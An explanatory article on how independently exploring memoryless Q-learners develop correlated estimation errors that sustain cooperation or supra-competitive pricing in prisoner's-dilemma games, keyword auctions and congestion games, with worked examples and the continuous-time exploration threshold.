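# How correlated estimation errors can sustain non-competitive outcomes among independently exploring learning agents

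## Agents that learn their payoffs by trial and error

Spontaneous coupling is a statistical link that can form between the payoff estimates of agents that learn separately in the same environment. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) introduced the term in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* to explain a pattern in their simulations. Simple learning programs, each maximising its own profit, spent long periods at outcomes where all of them earned more than they would have under competition. The programs exchanged no messages, could not threaten one another, and experimented at random, independently of one another.

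Among sellers, a non-competitive outcome means high prices, so most of the literature comes from economists who study pricing software. The mechanism is more general, though, and can arise where agents' payoffs depend on what all of them do and their learning rule doesn't account for this. A small game is enough to show both features.

### The investment game

Alice and Bob each have 2 dollars. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to put both dollars into a common pool or keep them. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and they then split it equally, even if only one of them paid in. Paying in counts as cooperating (C) and keeping the money as defecting (D).

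If both invest, the pool of 4 dollars becomes 4g and each gets 2g. If only Alice invests, her 2 dollars become 2g, which they split equally. She ends with g, and Bob ends with 2 + g because he kept his own 2 dollars. If neither invests, each ends with 2. The table lists Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2g, 2g | g, 2 + g |
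| Alice defects | 2 + g, g | 2, 2 |

An action profile is the list of actions that all agents take in one period, so this game has four action profiles. With g = 1.8, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3.6 and mutual defection gives each 2. If only one agent invests, it gets 1.8 and the other gets 3.8.

A profitable deviation is a change of action that would raise one agent's payoff if the others kept doing what they do. If Bob cooperates, Alice can raise her payoff from 2g to 2 + g by defecting. If Bob defects, she can raise it from g to 2 by defecting too. Her gain is 2 − g in both cases, or 0.2 dollars at g = 1.8. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning an action that gives the highest payoff whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of actions from which no agent has a profitable deviation. The only one here is mutual defection, even though each player would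 earn 2g − 2 more if they both cooperated. Games with this ordering of payoffs are called prisoner's dilemmas.

Raising g reduces the temptation to defect and increases the reward for joint investment, but it does not change the equilibrium while g is below 2. A player who understands the payoff table and plays only once should still defect.

### Q-learning

Alice and Bob are now programs that play this game repeatedly without access to the table. Each has information only about its own actions and payoffs. The standard program in this literature is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in a fixed environment.

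In the investment game a Q-learner stores two numbers, Q(C) and Q(D). These are its value estimates: what it expects each of its own actions to earn, counting future payoffs as well as the current one. After taking action a and receiving payoff r, it revises the estimate for that action:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max\{Q(C), Q(D)\} - Q(a)\,\big]$$

The first two terms in the bracket are the payoff just received and the discounted value of continuing with whichever action now looks better. Subtracting the old estimate from their sum gives the surprise. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the surprise that the agent adds to its old estimate. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much future payoffs count. An agent that earned r in every period would end with an estimate of r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and g = 1.8, permanent mutual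 cooperation is therefore worth 36 and permanent mutual defection 20.

Suppose α = 0.05 and Alice's estimates are 30 for cooperating and 28 for defecting. She and Bob both cooperate, and she receives 3.6. The new evidence is 3.6 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.6, so Q(C) rises to 30.03. Had Bob defected, she would have received 1.8 and Q(C) would have fallen to 29.94. In both cases Q(D) stays at 28, because the agent updates only the estimate for the action it took (played-action-only updating).

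An agent that always chose the action with the higher estimate might never discover that the lower estimate was wrong, so it has to experiment. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks at random from all its actions, including that one. With two actions and an exploration rate ε of 0.1, it departs from its favourite in 5% of periods. Exploration is independent when each agent's random draws are unaffected by the others'. If Alice and Bob both favour cooperation and explore independently at this rate, they both defect in about one period in 400.

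### What the estimates leave out

Alice's payoff table has four entries, but she keeps only two estimates, one for each of her actions. Cooperation earned her 3.6 in some periods and 1.8 in others, depending on what Bob did, and the learning rule combines these payoffs into one estimate. Banchio and Mantegazza call Q-learning misspecified when agents use it in a game, because it treats payoffs as a function of the agent's own action alone.

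Some algebra shows what the missing variable can do. Let p be the share of periods in which Bob cooperates among those in which Alice cooperates, and q the share in which he cooperates among those in which she defects. Her average payoff from cooperating is then g(1 + p), and from defecting it is 2 + gq. Leave aside the term for future payoffs, which enters both estimates in the same way. Cooperation has the better record when

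$$p - q > \frac{2 - g}{g}$$

At g = 1.8 the right-hand side is about 0.11. Suppose, for example, that Bob cooperated in 80% of the periods in which Alice cooperated and in 60% of those in which she defected. Her records would then show a higher average payoff for cooperation, even though defecting would have earned her 0.2 dollars more in every period in which she cooperated. At g = 1.2 the gap between p and q would have to exceed two thirds.

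Bob chooses without seeing Alice's choice, so her action does not affect his in the same period. The two shares can still differ if she cooperated and defected at different times, when Bob was behaving differently. This produces an estimation error, which is the gap between an agent's value estimate for an action and what that action would earn against the others' current behavior. Q(D) can be far out of date because Alice updates it only when she defects.

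### Fixed opponents and learning opponents

This problem does not last if the opponent's behavior stays the same. If Bob cooperates with the same probability in every period, regardless of what has happened before, p and q agree in the long run. Suppose he cooperates 95% of the time and g = 1.8. Alice earns 3.51 on average from cooperating and 3.71 from defecting, and with enough trials of each she will learn that defecting earns more.

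Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 under certain conditions. Payoffs must be bounded, and the average payoff and the probability of each next state must depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. Its learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that experience can overcome any starting value, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that noise eventually averages out. A game against opponents with fixed strategies meets the condition on payoffs and transitions, so if the other conditions also hold, the agent learns a best response to those strategies.

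Most simulations in this field already depart from the theorem by holding the learning rate constant. Alice's estimates would then keep fluctuating around the right values even if Bob's strategy were fixed. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) defend this choice in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, arguing that a constant rate keeps an algorithm responsive when payoffs change.

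The more serious departure from the theorem's assumptions is that Bob learns too. His actions depend on his estimates, which depend on payoffs that Alice's past actions helped to determine. Her average payoff from cooperating may therefore differ from what it was a thousand periods ago, so the theorem no longer applies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same distinction, explaining that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when their strategies are fixed but fails when they are learning. The problem is not limited to Q-learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm achieves both rationality and convergence in general games, where rationality means learning a best response to opponents that do not change.

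Q-learners often settle down in practice even without a guarantee that they will. A changing opponent does not by itself explain cooperation, because the best response in the investment game never changes. Defection beats cooperation by 2 − g whether Bob is generous or hostile, so Alice would not need to predict what he will do if she could compare her two actions against the same behaviour from Bob. She has difficulty because she compares estimates that she formed at different times.

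### From investments to prices

Banchio and Mantegazza also give a version of the game with two sellers. Each has zero costs and charges either 0.5 or 2. The number of units buyers purchase in total is 3 minus the lower price. They buy from the cheaper seller, and if the prices are equal, the sellers split the sales. Each seller earns 1 when both price high and 0.625 when both price low. A seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 1.25, and the rival earns nothing. The payoffs are ordered as in the investment game, with "price high" corresponding to "cooperate" and "price low" to "defect".

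The low price, 0.5, is dominant and is therefore the Nash equilibrium price. A supra-competitive price is any price above the equilibrium price of the game played once, so here the supra-competitive price is 2. This definition compares prices with the equilibrium price rather than the cost of production, so sellers can charge the "competitive" price of 0.5 and still make a profit.

The mathematics of the high-price outcome is the same in economics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that includes Q-learning), but the two fields judge it differently. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) points out that economists treat this behaviour as collusion, which harms consumers, while reinforcement learning researchers usually want their agents to cooperate and count it as a success.

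### Cooperation without the means to punish

Economists have long used reward-punishment strategies to explain how sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. A seller using such a strategy keeps its price high as long as its rival does, and answers a price cut with a temporary cut of its own, so undercutting brings a small gain now and a larger loss later. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that Q-learners that could observe past prices learned strategies of this kind, but later work disputes that interpretation.

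Such a strategy requires memory. The agents that Meylahn and Schäfer study condition on both players' last actions, so each distinguishes four situations and keeps eight value estimates. These estimates can express 16 rules, including "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if the two players acted alike in the previous period and defects if they acted differently. The learner in the investment game is what researchers call memoryless. It has two estimates and, apart from its experiments, two possible rules: cooperate or defect. Past payoffs affect its estimates, but it cannot make its next action depend on whether Bob has just defected.

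Banchio and Mantegazza ran pairs of memoryless agents in the investment game with ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, and set all initial estimates above the game's highest possible payoff. The pairs learned mutual defection only when g was low. When g was high, both agents rated cooperation above defection for a large part of the last 20,000 of 100,000 periods, with irregular lapses into defection. Retaliation cannot explain this cooperation, because agents without memory cannot retaliate, and a change in the dominant strategy cannot explain it either, because that strategy was the same at every g.

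The finding also appears in other games. Calvano and colleagues discuss an early case from 2008, in which Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak let Q-learners choose how much to produce. The learners restricted output, which raised prices, and they restricted it even more when they had no memory and cared only about the current period. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) lists further simulations with memoryless agents in auctions and financial markets.

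For a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, Xu and Zhao proved that memoryless Q-learners spend almost all of their time at the Nash equilibrium in the very long run, provided that exploration is rare but never stops. Cooperation therefore cannot be permanent in these games, but the learners can take extremely long to reach the equilibrium, and this time grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. Xu and Zhao attribute the long survival of cooperation to experiments with unprofitable actions, such as prices far below the rival's. These experiments inflate the estimates for such actions again after experience has lowered them, and the learning process then moves towards the equilibrium and away from it much like a random walk. When they reran the investment game with an exploration rate of one in 100,000, they found cooperation only from about g = 1.6 upward.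 Defecting is never unprofitable in that game, but they argue that when g is high, the gain from it is small enough to have a similar effect.

Calvano and colleagues suspected that Waltman and Kaymak had observed a failure to learn the best strategy. Memoryless agents that cooperate in the investment game certainly fail in this way, because defecting is the dominant strategy. But if Alice's and Bob's errors were independent, one agent should often cooperate while the other defects, and the lone cooperator's estimate of the payoff from cooperating would fall quickly. In the simulations, the two agents repeatedly tend to be wrong at the same time and in the same direction, although each explores independently.

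## How independent exploration still produces shared errors

Alice and Bob draw their experiments separately, but they learn from the same action profiles, so one agent's random draw can change both agents' estimates. If Alice tries defecting while Bob cooperates at g = 1.8, she receives 3.8 dollars and raises her estimate for defecting. Bob receives 1.8 dollars and lowers his estimate for cooperating, so both agents move towards defection.

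Banchio and Mantegazza explain the cooperation in their simulations with a cycle. The agents cooperate for a while, start defecting one shortly after the other, and then return to cooperation almost together. Because they return almost together, they learn very little about what cooperation earns against an agent that keeps defecting.

### One full cycle

Suppose both agents have cooperated for so long that all their estimates are close to the value of mutual cooperation. At an exploration rate of 0.1, each still defects in about one period in 20. A lone defection produces a surprise of 2 − g, or 0.2 at g = 1.8. Each one raises Q(D) slightly, until Q(D) overtakes Q(C) for one agent. If that agent is Alice, she now defects in almost every period.

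Bob keeps cooperating but now receives g instead of 2g. His surprise is −g, or −1.8, nine times the size of the gain that led Alice to switch. His Q(C) soon drops below his Q(D), and he starts defecting too.

Each agent now receives 2 in most periods, a surprise of about 2 − 2g, or −1.6. Both agents update Q(D) in 19 periods out of 20, so it falls quickly. They update Q(C) only when they happen to cooperate, so it stays near the level it reached during joint cooperation. Once Q(D) falls below Q(C), an agent starts cooperating again. If both do so at about the same time, each receives 2g again and the high estimate for cooperation looks correct.

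These surprises are the same size when agents count future payoffs. With γ = 0.9, the estimates are about ten times as large, but the update also adds 0.9 times the higher estimate to the payoff. If both estimates are near 36, the surprise after a payoff r is r + 32.4 − 36 = r − 3.6.

The cycle also shows why g matters even though defection is dominant at every g. At g = 1.2, a lone defection brings a surprise of 0.8 instead of 0.2, so Q(D) overtakes Q(C) after fewer trials. Joint defection then gives each agent only 0.4 less than joint cooperation, so Q(D) falls slowly and the agents spend longer defecting. This gives them more time to try cooperating against a defector and learn how low the payoff is.

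### A three-period example

In this example, g = 1.8, α = 0.05, and γ = 0, so each estimate refers to a single period's payoff. Alice's estimates are 3.50 for cooperating and 3.51 for defecting. Bob's are 3.50 and 3.45. Neither agent makes a random trial in these three periods, so each takes the action with the higher estimate.

| Period | Alice | Bob | Alice's Q(C) and Q(D) afterwards | Bob's Q(C) and Q(D) afterwards |
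|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.50 and 3.51 | 3.50 and 3.45 |
| 1 | defects, gets 3.8 | cooperates, gets 1.8 | 3.50 and 3.5245 | 3.415 and 3.45 |
| 2 | defects, gets 2 | defects, gets 2 | 3.50 and 3.448 | 3.415 and 3.378 |
| 3 | cooperates, gets 3.6 | cooperates, gets 3.6 | 3.505 and 3.448 | 3.424 and 3.378 |

In period 1, Alice adds 5% of the difference between 3.8 and 3.51 to Q(D). Bob subtracts 5% of the difference between 3.50 and 1.8 from Q(C), which is enough to make him prefer defection. In period 2, they both defect, and each agent's estimate for defecting drops below their estimate for cooperating. They both cooperate in period 3, without either knowing what the other would do.

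Each of them would still have earned 0.2 more by defecting in period 3. Alice's Q(C) rose anyway, because her payoff of 3.6 was higher than her old estimate of 3.50. She has never cooperated while Bob was defecting. If Bob had defected permanently, she would have had to cooperate alone for 42 periods before Q(C) fell from 3.50 to below 2, the payoff from mutual defection.

Bob cooperated alone in period 1, which lowered his Q(C) by 0.085. Twelve periods of joint cooperation are enough to bring it back to 3.50. Either agent could have learned more from a trial of cooperation during the lapse into joint defection, but the lapse lasted only one period, and Alice had a 5% chance of trying cooperation in that period.

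The next lapse depends on random trials of defection. While Bob cooperates in 95% of periods, cooperating earns Alice 3.51 on average, and she needs four lone defections to lift Q(D) from 3.448 above that level. At one trial every 20 periods, that takes about 80 periods. Bob's trials can make her switch sooner, because each one temporarily lowers her Q(C) by about 0.085. Because estimates for defecting rise slowly and fall fast, Alice and Bob cooperate most of the time.

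The agents need not return to cooperation at exactly the same time. Suppose Bob's Q(D) had started at 3.495 instead of 3.45. After period 2 it would be 3.420, still above his Q(C) of 3.415, so he would defect again in period 3 while Alice cooperated. Her Q(C) would then drop to 3.415, and she would go back to defecting. After both defected in period 4, her Q(D) would be 3.376 and his 3.367, so both would cooperate in period 5. The mistimed return would delay cooperation by two periods and leave both agents with the same estimate for cooperating, 3.415.

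### The comparison that goes wrong

The agents do notice some profitable deviations. During joint cooperation, they learn from their trials that defecting alone yields a higher payoff, which eventually ends the cooperative phase. Bob also reacts correctly when Alice starts defecting, because he learns from his own payoffs that cooperating has become a bad choice.

The agents' estimates go wrong during joint defection. When Bob is defecting, Alice should compare the 2 dollars she gets from defecting with the 1.8 she would get from cooperating. But her Q(D) has already fallen in response to Bob's defection, while her Q(C) still reflects the periods when he cooperated. Returning to cooperation therefore looks like an improvement to her, even though it would cost her 0.2 dollars if Bob kept defecting.

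The estimation errors give an exact condition for this mistake. Let e(C) and e(D) be the errors in Alice's two estimates, counted as positive when the estimate is too high. Cooperating always earns 2 − g less than defecting, so

$$Q(C) - Q(D) = e(C) - e(D) - (2-g)$$

and Alice prefers cooperation exactly when

$$e(C) - e(D) > 2 - g$$

An error that inflates both estimates equally cancels out and leaves their ranking unchanged. After period 2 of the example, measured against a defecting Bob, Alice's estimate for cooperating is 1.70 too high and her estimate for defecting is 1.448 too high. The difference is 0.252, just above the 0.2 needed to reverse the ranking. Bob's errors are 1.615 and 1.378, a difference of about 0.24, so he also wrongly ranks cooperating above defecting at the same time.

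When both agents cooperate in period 3, the payoffs change, so that cooperating earns 3.6 and defecting would earn 3.8. Alice's estimates, which had been far too high, are now too low by 0.10 for cooperating and 0.352 for defecting. Bob's are too low as well. Alice's two errors still differ by 0.252, so she still ranks the actions wrongly. But she receives only the payoff for cooperating, which is close to her estimate, so she won't find out that Q(D) is too low until she next tries defecting.

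If Bob had continued to defect, the other agent would have received a payoff of 1.8 for cooperating and updated her estimate accordingly. His return to cooperation prevents this, and her return does the same for him. Banchio and Mantegazza describe this as simultaneous deviations reinforcing the estimation error.

### Independent draws, correlated play

The agents' random draws stay independent throughout the cycle, but their estimates become correlated because both agents update them using payoffs from the same action profiles. The estimates determine which action each agent favors, so the agents tend to favor the same action at the same time. When they play the same action, they receive the same payoff, which keeps their estimates moving in the same direction. As a result, the agents play symmetric action profiles "too often", as Banchio and Mantegazza put it.

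A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose both agents favor cooperation in 80% of periods and both favor defection in the other 20%, and each independently departs from its favorite 5% of the time. Each agent then cooperates in 77% of periods. They both cooperate in about 72% of periods, compared with about 59% if their actions were independent over the whole run.

The records they build up are misleading even though their experiments are independent. Bob cooperates in 94% of the periods in which Alice cooperates, but in only 21% of those in which she defects. At g = 1.8, her average payoff is therefore 3.49 from cooperating and 2.37 from defecting. Separating the two phases gives the opposite ranking:

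| | Average payoff from cooperating | Average payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both favor cooperation | 3.51 | 3.71 |
| Both favor defection | 1.89 | 2.09 |
| All periods together | 3.49 | 2.37 |

Defecting pays 0.2 more in each phase, but most of Alice's defections happen in the phase in which both actions pay badly. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. A Q-learner gives recent payoffs more weight instead of averaging over the whole run, and it switches as soon as the ranking changes, so its two estimates stay much closer together than 3.49 and 2.37. But it makes the same kind of mistake because it also pools payoffs from different phases.

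More random trials would help Alice only if she made enough in each phase to keep both estimates up to date. A high enough exploration rate does remove the cooperative outcome, but at the low rates common in this literature, she learns about defecting mostly from periods when Bob is defecting too.

### How often the cycle appears in simulations

Banchio and Mantegazza ran the investment game 100 times at each of 11 values of g between 1 and 2. Every early payoff fell below the agents' high starting estimates, so the agents switched between the two actions many times before their estimates settled.

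A run counted as having learned mutual defection, the outcome at low values of g, if both agents defected in more than half of the last 20,000 periods. Banchio and Mantegazza show one sample run at each g for the share of time in which an agent rated cooperation at least as highly as defection, so these results give less evidence of how much runs differ.

Their plot of the last 500 periods of a run at g = 1.8 shows the cycle. Q(C) is usually higher than Q(D). It occasionally drops below Q(D), but Q(D) then falls and Q(C) is higher again almost immediately. The plotted values lie near 3.5, although estimates with γ = 0.9 should be near 35, so the plot's scale seems inconsistent with the stated settings. The order of events still matches the explanation.

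The starting estimates affect the outcome. Banchio and Mantegazza also ran 50 simulations at g = 1.8 from each point on a grid of starting values between 15 and 40. The agents cooperated more than half the time in every run from some starting points, but in only a fraction of runs from others. When Alice and Bob started with different estimates, they coupled less often, but the pattern across values of g was similar. Identical starting values are not essential, since the first random trial makes the agents' estimates differ.

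Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, separately simulated the same game with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. After 100,000 periods, 1,000 runs with g = 1.7 and ε = 0.1 fell into two clusters. In one, both agents had high estimates for both actions, as the cycle predicts. In the other, all estimates were low and the agents had not coupled. Coupling is therefore probabilistic even where conditions favor it, and an average over all runs would describe neither group well.

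Conjeaud detected no coupling below g = 1.4. This seems to conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza's theory, which allows coupling at lower values. Conjeaud suggests that the detection method may explain the difference, but concludes that the probability of coupling is negligible when g is too low.

In these simulations, the agents also went through asymmetric phases between joint cooperation and joint defection, when only one of them had switched. These phases tended to favor the agent that explored more, which discovered sooner that defecting earned a higher reward and exploited the other until it defected too. A large difference in exploration rates made coupling less likely. If Alice explores much more than Bob, she often defects while both favor cooperation, so his Q(C) never rises far enough to keep him cooperating.

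### Earlier findings and larger groups

The cycle was known before it had this name. *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* (Wunder, Littman and Babes, 2010) studied an idealized version of Q-learning with extremely small learning steps. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents' behavior never settled, and they cooperated most of the time. The pattern persisted at all learning rates, so large updates cannot be the cause. Wunder and colleagues named the phases after stages of a conflict: peace, "aggressive war", domination and rebellion. Rebellion then leads either back to peace or to "total war", in which both agents defect.

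A comparison learning rule, which stores the probability of choosing each action and gradually shifts it towards the action with the higher payoff, settled on defection in the same game. A Q-learner instead changes its preferred action abruptly, so one action's estimated value is rarely updated and can stay high after the action has stopped being a good choice. Banchio and Mantegazza's contribution was to interpret this as a link between the two agents' errors and to work out which features of a learning rule produce it.

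Temporary cooperation does not seem to require an abrupt switch. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) examines agents that use Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. Earlier equations predicted that the behavior of such agents in a prisoner's dilemma would settle after a few hundred steps. In the new simulations, some pairs were still cooperating after 100,000 steps, and learning could also end in oscillations that appeared only after millions of steps.

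Cycles can also arise among many agents. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, studied memoryless Q-learners that repeatedly choose between three routes to the same destination. If half the learners take the upper route and half take the lower one, every trip takes 1.5 units of time. A learner that switches alone to the third route, which crosses between the other two, needs about 1 unit. But when every learner uses the crossing, which is the Nash equilibrium, every trip takes 2 units.

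With the right learning rates, the population jumped from the equilibrium towards the better outcome and then drifted back. Average travel times over these cycles were shorter than in equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to agents being too slow to update their estimates for routes they have not taken. No driver had learned a strategy for rewarding or punishing the others. Earlier simulations by Carissimo had produced similar results with 100 players.

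A larger group can still make cooperation harder to maintain. Conjeaud extended the investment game so that each agent earns the average of its payoffs against all the others. With the exploration rate fixed at 0.079, payoffs fell as the number of agents rose.

Most of these simulations give all agents identical settings, which their owners might not choose. Conjeaud proved that when two owners each choose an exploration rate to maximize their own long-run payoff, both earn more than the one-shot Nash payoff in every equilibrium. In the simulations, however, owners tended to choose more exploration than was best for them jointly. Cooperation fared worse when Carissimo and colleagues let the designers of routing programs choose learning rates. In equilibrium, the designers chose unequal rates, and the outcome was little or no better than if everyone took the crossing.

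### Splitting a market for keywords

Banchio and Mantegazza also found coupling in a game with more actions and noisier payoffs. Two advertisers, Alice.net and Bob.com, each choose one of three search keywords to bid on: Alice.net's brand, Bob.com's brand or a neutral keyword. An advertiser that wins the ad slot gets a click with probability 1 on its own brand, 0.6 on the neutral keyword and 0.2 on its rival's brand.

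In every auction, each advertiser draws a new value for a click, between 1 and 2. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, or a minimum price of 1 if the other did not bid. The learning programs always bid their true value and choose only which of the three keywords to bid on, which gives them eight possible actions. Bidding on all three is dominant, because a winner never pays more than the click is worth to it and a loser pays nothing.

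The advertisers would nevertheless both earn more if each left the other's brand alone. An advertiser without a competitor pays 1 for a click worth 1.5 on average, so its own brand earns it 0.5 per round. If both bid on a keyword, each earns on average one sixth of its click probability. The expected payoffs per round are therefore

$$\text{both bid on everything: } \tfrac{1}{6}(1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.3$$

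$$\text{both avoid the rival's brand: } \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.6) = 0.6$$

The incentives resemble the investment game with a high g. If Alice.net adds Bob.com's brand to its bids, it gains only about 0.033 per round, while Bob.com loses about 0.33 and responds strongly.

The programs played 50 runs of a million rounds each, with α = 0.005, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. In 18 runs, both learned to bid only on their own brand and the neutral keyword, and in the other 32, both learned to bid on everything. Their choices matched in every run. If each program had independently had a 36% chance of learning to avoid its rival's brand, about 23 of the 50 runs would have ended with only one program doing so.

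The advertisers did not always keep the market divided throughout a run. Banchio and Mantegazza plot the estimates from one simulation, in which experiments eventually led one advertiser to start bidding on the other's brand. The second advertiser's payoff dropped sharply, and it went back to bidding on everything. Both then earned less, but their estimates for avoiding each other's brands remained high from the earlier rounds, and both returned at the same time to splitting the market.

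## When the cooperative state exists: the continuous-time model

In simulations, the cycle appears at some settings and not at others. To explain where the limits lie, Banchio and Mantegazza replaced the random learning process with a smooth one that they could solve. The solution gives an exploration rate above which Alice and Bob cannot sustain cooperation. For lower rates, it predicts how they divide their time between favoring cooperation and favoring defection.

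### From random steps to smooth motion

Alice's estimates move in jumps that depend on her random draws and Bob's. The fluid approximation replaces these jumps with smooth motion described by a differential equation.

Banchio and Mantegazza first let the agents play at random times, once per unit of time on average. This changes only the timing of the updates. They then increase the average rate to n times per unit of time and divide every update by n. The estimates still move at the same average speed, but each random draw has less effect. As n grows, the randomness averages out and the path of the estimates approaches a smooth curve. The velocity at each point of the curve is the average update that the agents would make there.

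The proof uses a 1970 theorem by Thomas Kurtz, which extends the law of large numbers to random processes. Over any fixed period, the probability that the random path strays from the curve by more than a chosen margin falls to zero as n grows. This holds only while neither agent's favorite action changes, because an epsilon-greedy agent's behavior changes abruptly when its favorite action does.

### The equations of motion

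Suppose Alice and Bob have the same settings and the same starting estimates. The smooth motion then keeps their estimates equal, so one pair of numbers, Q(C) and Q(D), describes both agents. Let h = ε/2, the probability that an agent departs from its favorite action. While both favor cooperation, the estimates follow

$$\frac{dQ(C)}{dt} = \alpha(1-h)\,\big[\,g(2-h) + \gamma Q(C) - Q(C)\,\big]$$

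$$\frac{dQ(D)}{dt} = \alpha h\,\big[\,2 + g(1-h) + \gamma Q(C) - Q(D)\,\big]$$

Each bracket is the average prediction error for an action when the opponent cooperates with probability 1 − h. The factor in front is the learning rate times the probability of taking that action. At ε = 0.1, the agents take the action with the higher estimate 19 times as often as the other one, so a prediction error of the same size changes that action's estimate 19 times as fast.

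While both favor defection, the equations are

$$\frac{dQ(C)}{dt} = \alpha h\,\big[\,g(1+h) + \gamma Q(D) - Q(C)\,\big]$$

$$\frac{dQ(D)}{dt} = \alpha(1-h)\,\big[\,2 + gh + \gamma Q(D) - Q(D)\,\big]$$

This second pair has a rest point, where Q(D) is (2 + gh)/(1 − γ) and Q(C) is lower by 2 − g. With g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Q(D) is 20.9 and Q(C) is 20.7. Agents that reach this point keep favoring defection.

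The first pair has no rest point at which the agents favor cooperation. Q(C) would settle at g(2 − h)/(1 − γ), but Q(D) would eventually rise above that value as the agents tried defection. Cooperation can therefore last only if the agents keep switching.

### Resting between two actions

Switching happens on the line where Q(C) = Q(D). If both estimates equal q, every bracket above reduces to an average payoff minus z, where z = (1 − γ)q is the estimate converted into dollars per period. With g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the motion near the line depends on z:

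- Below about 2.10, the estimates move away from the line on both sides.
- Between about 2.10 and 3.50, they cross the line, and the agents go from favoring defection to favoring cooperation.
- Above about 3.50, they move towards the line from both sides.

In the highest range, Q(C) cannot rise any further, because cooperating earns at most 3.51 on average. Trying defection slowly raises Q(D), and joint defection quickly lowers it again. In the continuous-time model, this cycle shrinks until the agents stay permanently on the line and their estimates can only move along it.

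To describe the sliding, Banchio and Mantegazza use a method that Aleksei Filippov developed for equations with sudden changes. The velocity on the line is a weighted average of the velocities on its two sides. The weight w on the cooperative side is the share of time in which the agents favor cooperation, and its value is whatever keeps them on the line. At a boundary rest point, the weighted average is zero for both estimates:

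$$w(1-h)\,[\,g(2-h)-z\,] + (1-w)\,h\,[\,g(1+h)-z\,] = 0$$

$$w\,h\,[\,2+g(1-h)-z\,] + (1-w)(1-h)\,[\,2+gh-z\,] = 0$$

By the two equations, z is the average payoff over both phases from cooperating and also from defecting. The agents' recorded average payoffs are therefore the same for both actions, although defecting always yields 2 − g more.

With p and q again standing for how often Bob cooperates when Alice cooperates and when she defects, the two averages are equal when p − q = (2 − g)/g. For agents that switch together but experiment independently,

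$$p-q = \frac{w(1-w)(1-\varepsilon)^2}{h(1-h)+w(1-w)(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

This difference is largest at w = 1/2, where it equals (1 − ε)². More exploration makes the two phases look more alike, and beyond some rate the difference is too small to hide the gain from defecting.

### The exploration threshold

A boundary rest point that attracts the agents therefore requires (1 − ε)² to be greater than (2 − g)/g. This is the condition in Banchio and Mantegazza's Proposition 1:

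$$\varepsilon < 1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

Solving the two equations gives the value of the estimates at that point:

$$z = 1+g+\sqrt{(g-1)\left(g-1-\varepsilon g+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 g\right)}$$

Below the threshold, the agents end up at this point or at mutual defection, depending on where they start. Above it, they always end up at mutual defection. Two sentences elsewhere in the paper reverse the condition, implying that cooperation needs a high exploration rate. The formula for z shows that the rate must be below the threshold, because the term under the root is negative above it.

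Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived the same threshold for the donation game. In that game, cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent b. The investment game has the same structure, since investing costs 2 − g and gives the other agent g. Their threshold is 1 − √(c/b), and they also give a closed formula for the time share:

$$w=\frac12+\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{b(1-\varepsilon)^2-c}{b-c}}$$

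The table applies these formulas to the investment game.

| g | Cooperative state exists if ε is below | z at ε = 0.1 | Share of time favoring cooperation at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 2.331 | 86.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 2.923 | 97.0% |
| 1.8 | 0.67 | 3.509 | 99.3% |

At g = 1.8, the agents favor cooperation 99.3% of the time, but because they also experiment, they cooperate in about 94.3% of periods. The 99.3% share is so high because, at the rest point, Q(D) gains on Q(C) at only about 0.009α while the agents favor cooperation, and falls behind at about 1.27α, some 134 times as fast, while they favor defection.

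Alice and her opponent both favor defection only 0.7% of the time, but those periods distort her record by lowering her average payoff from defecting to 3.509. She defects in 95% of those periods and 5% of the others, so about one in eight of her defections occurs when her opponent also favors defection.

As ε rises towards the threshold, the share of time favoring cooperation falls towards one half, and the cooperative state disappears at the threshold before the share can fall further. Neither the threshold nor the time share depends on the learning rate or the discount factor, so the model predicts the same amount of cooperation even from agents that ignore the future.

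### How well the predictions match simulations

Banchio and Mantegazza plotted the predicted time shares against simulated ones and found a close fit. They attribute the remaining gap to periods when only one agent has switched, which the symmetric model leaves out. The worked example of the cycle is consistent with these results. Alice favored defection for two periods, and her next lapse came roughly 80 periods later, so she favored cooperation about 98% of the time.

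The formula also fits their plot of a run at g = 1.8, if we read the plotted values near 3.5 as payoffs per period.

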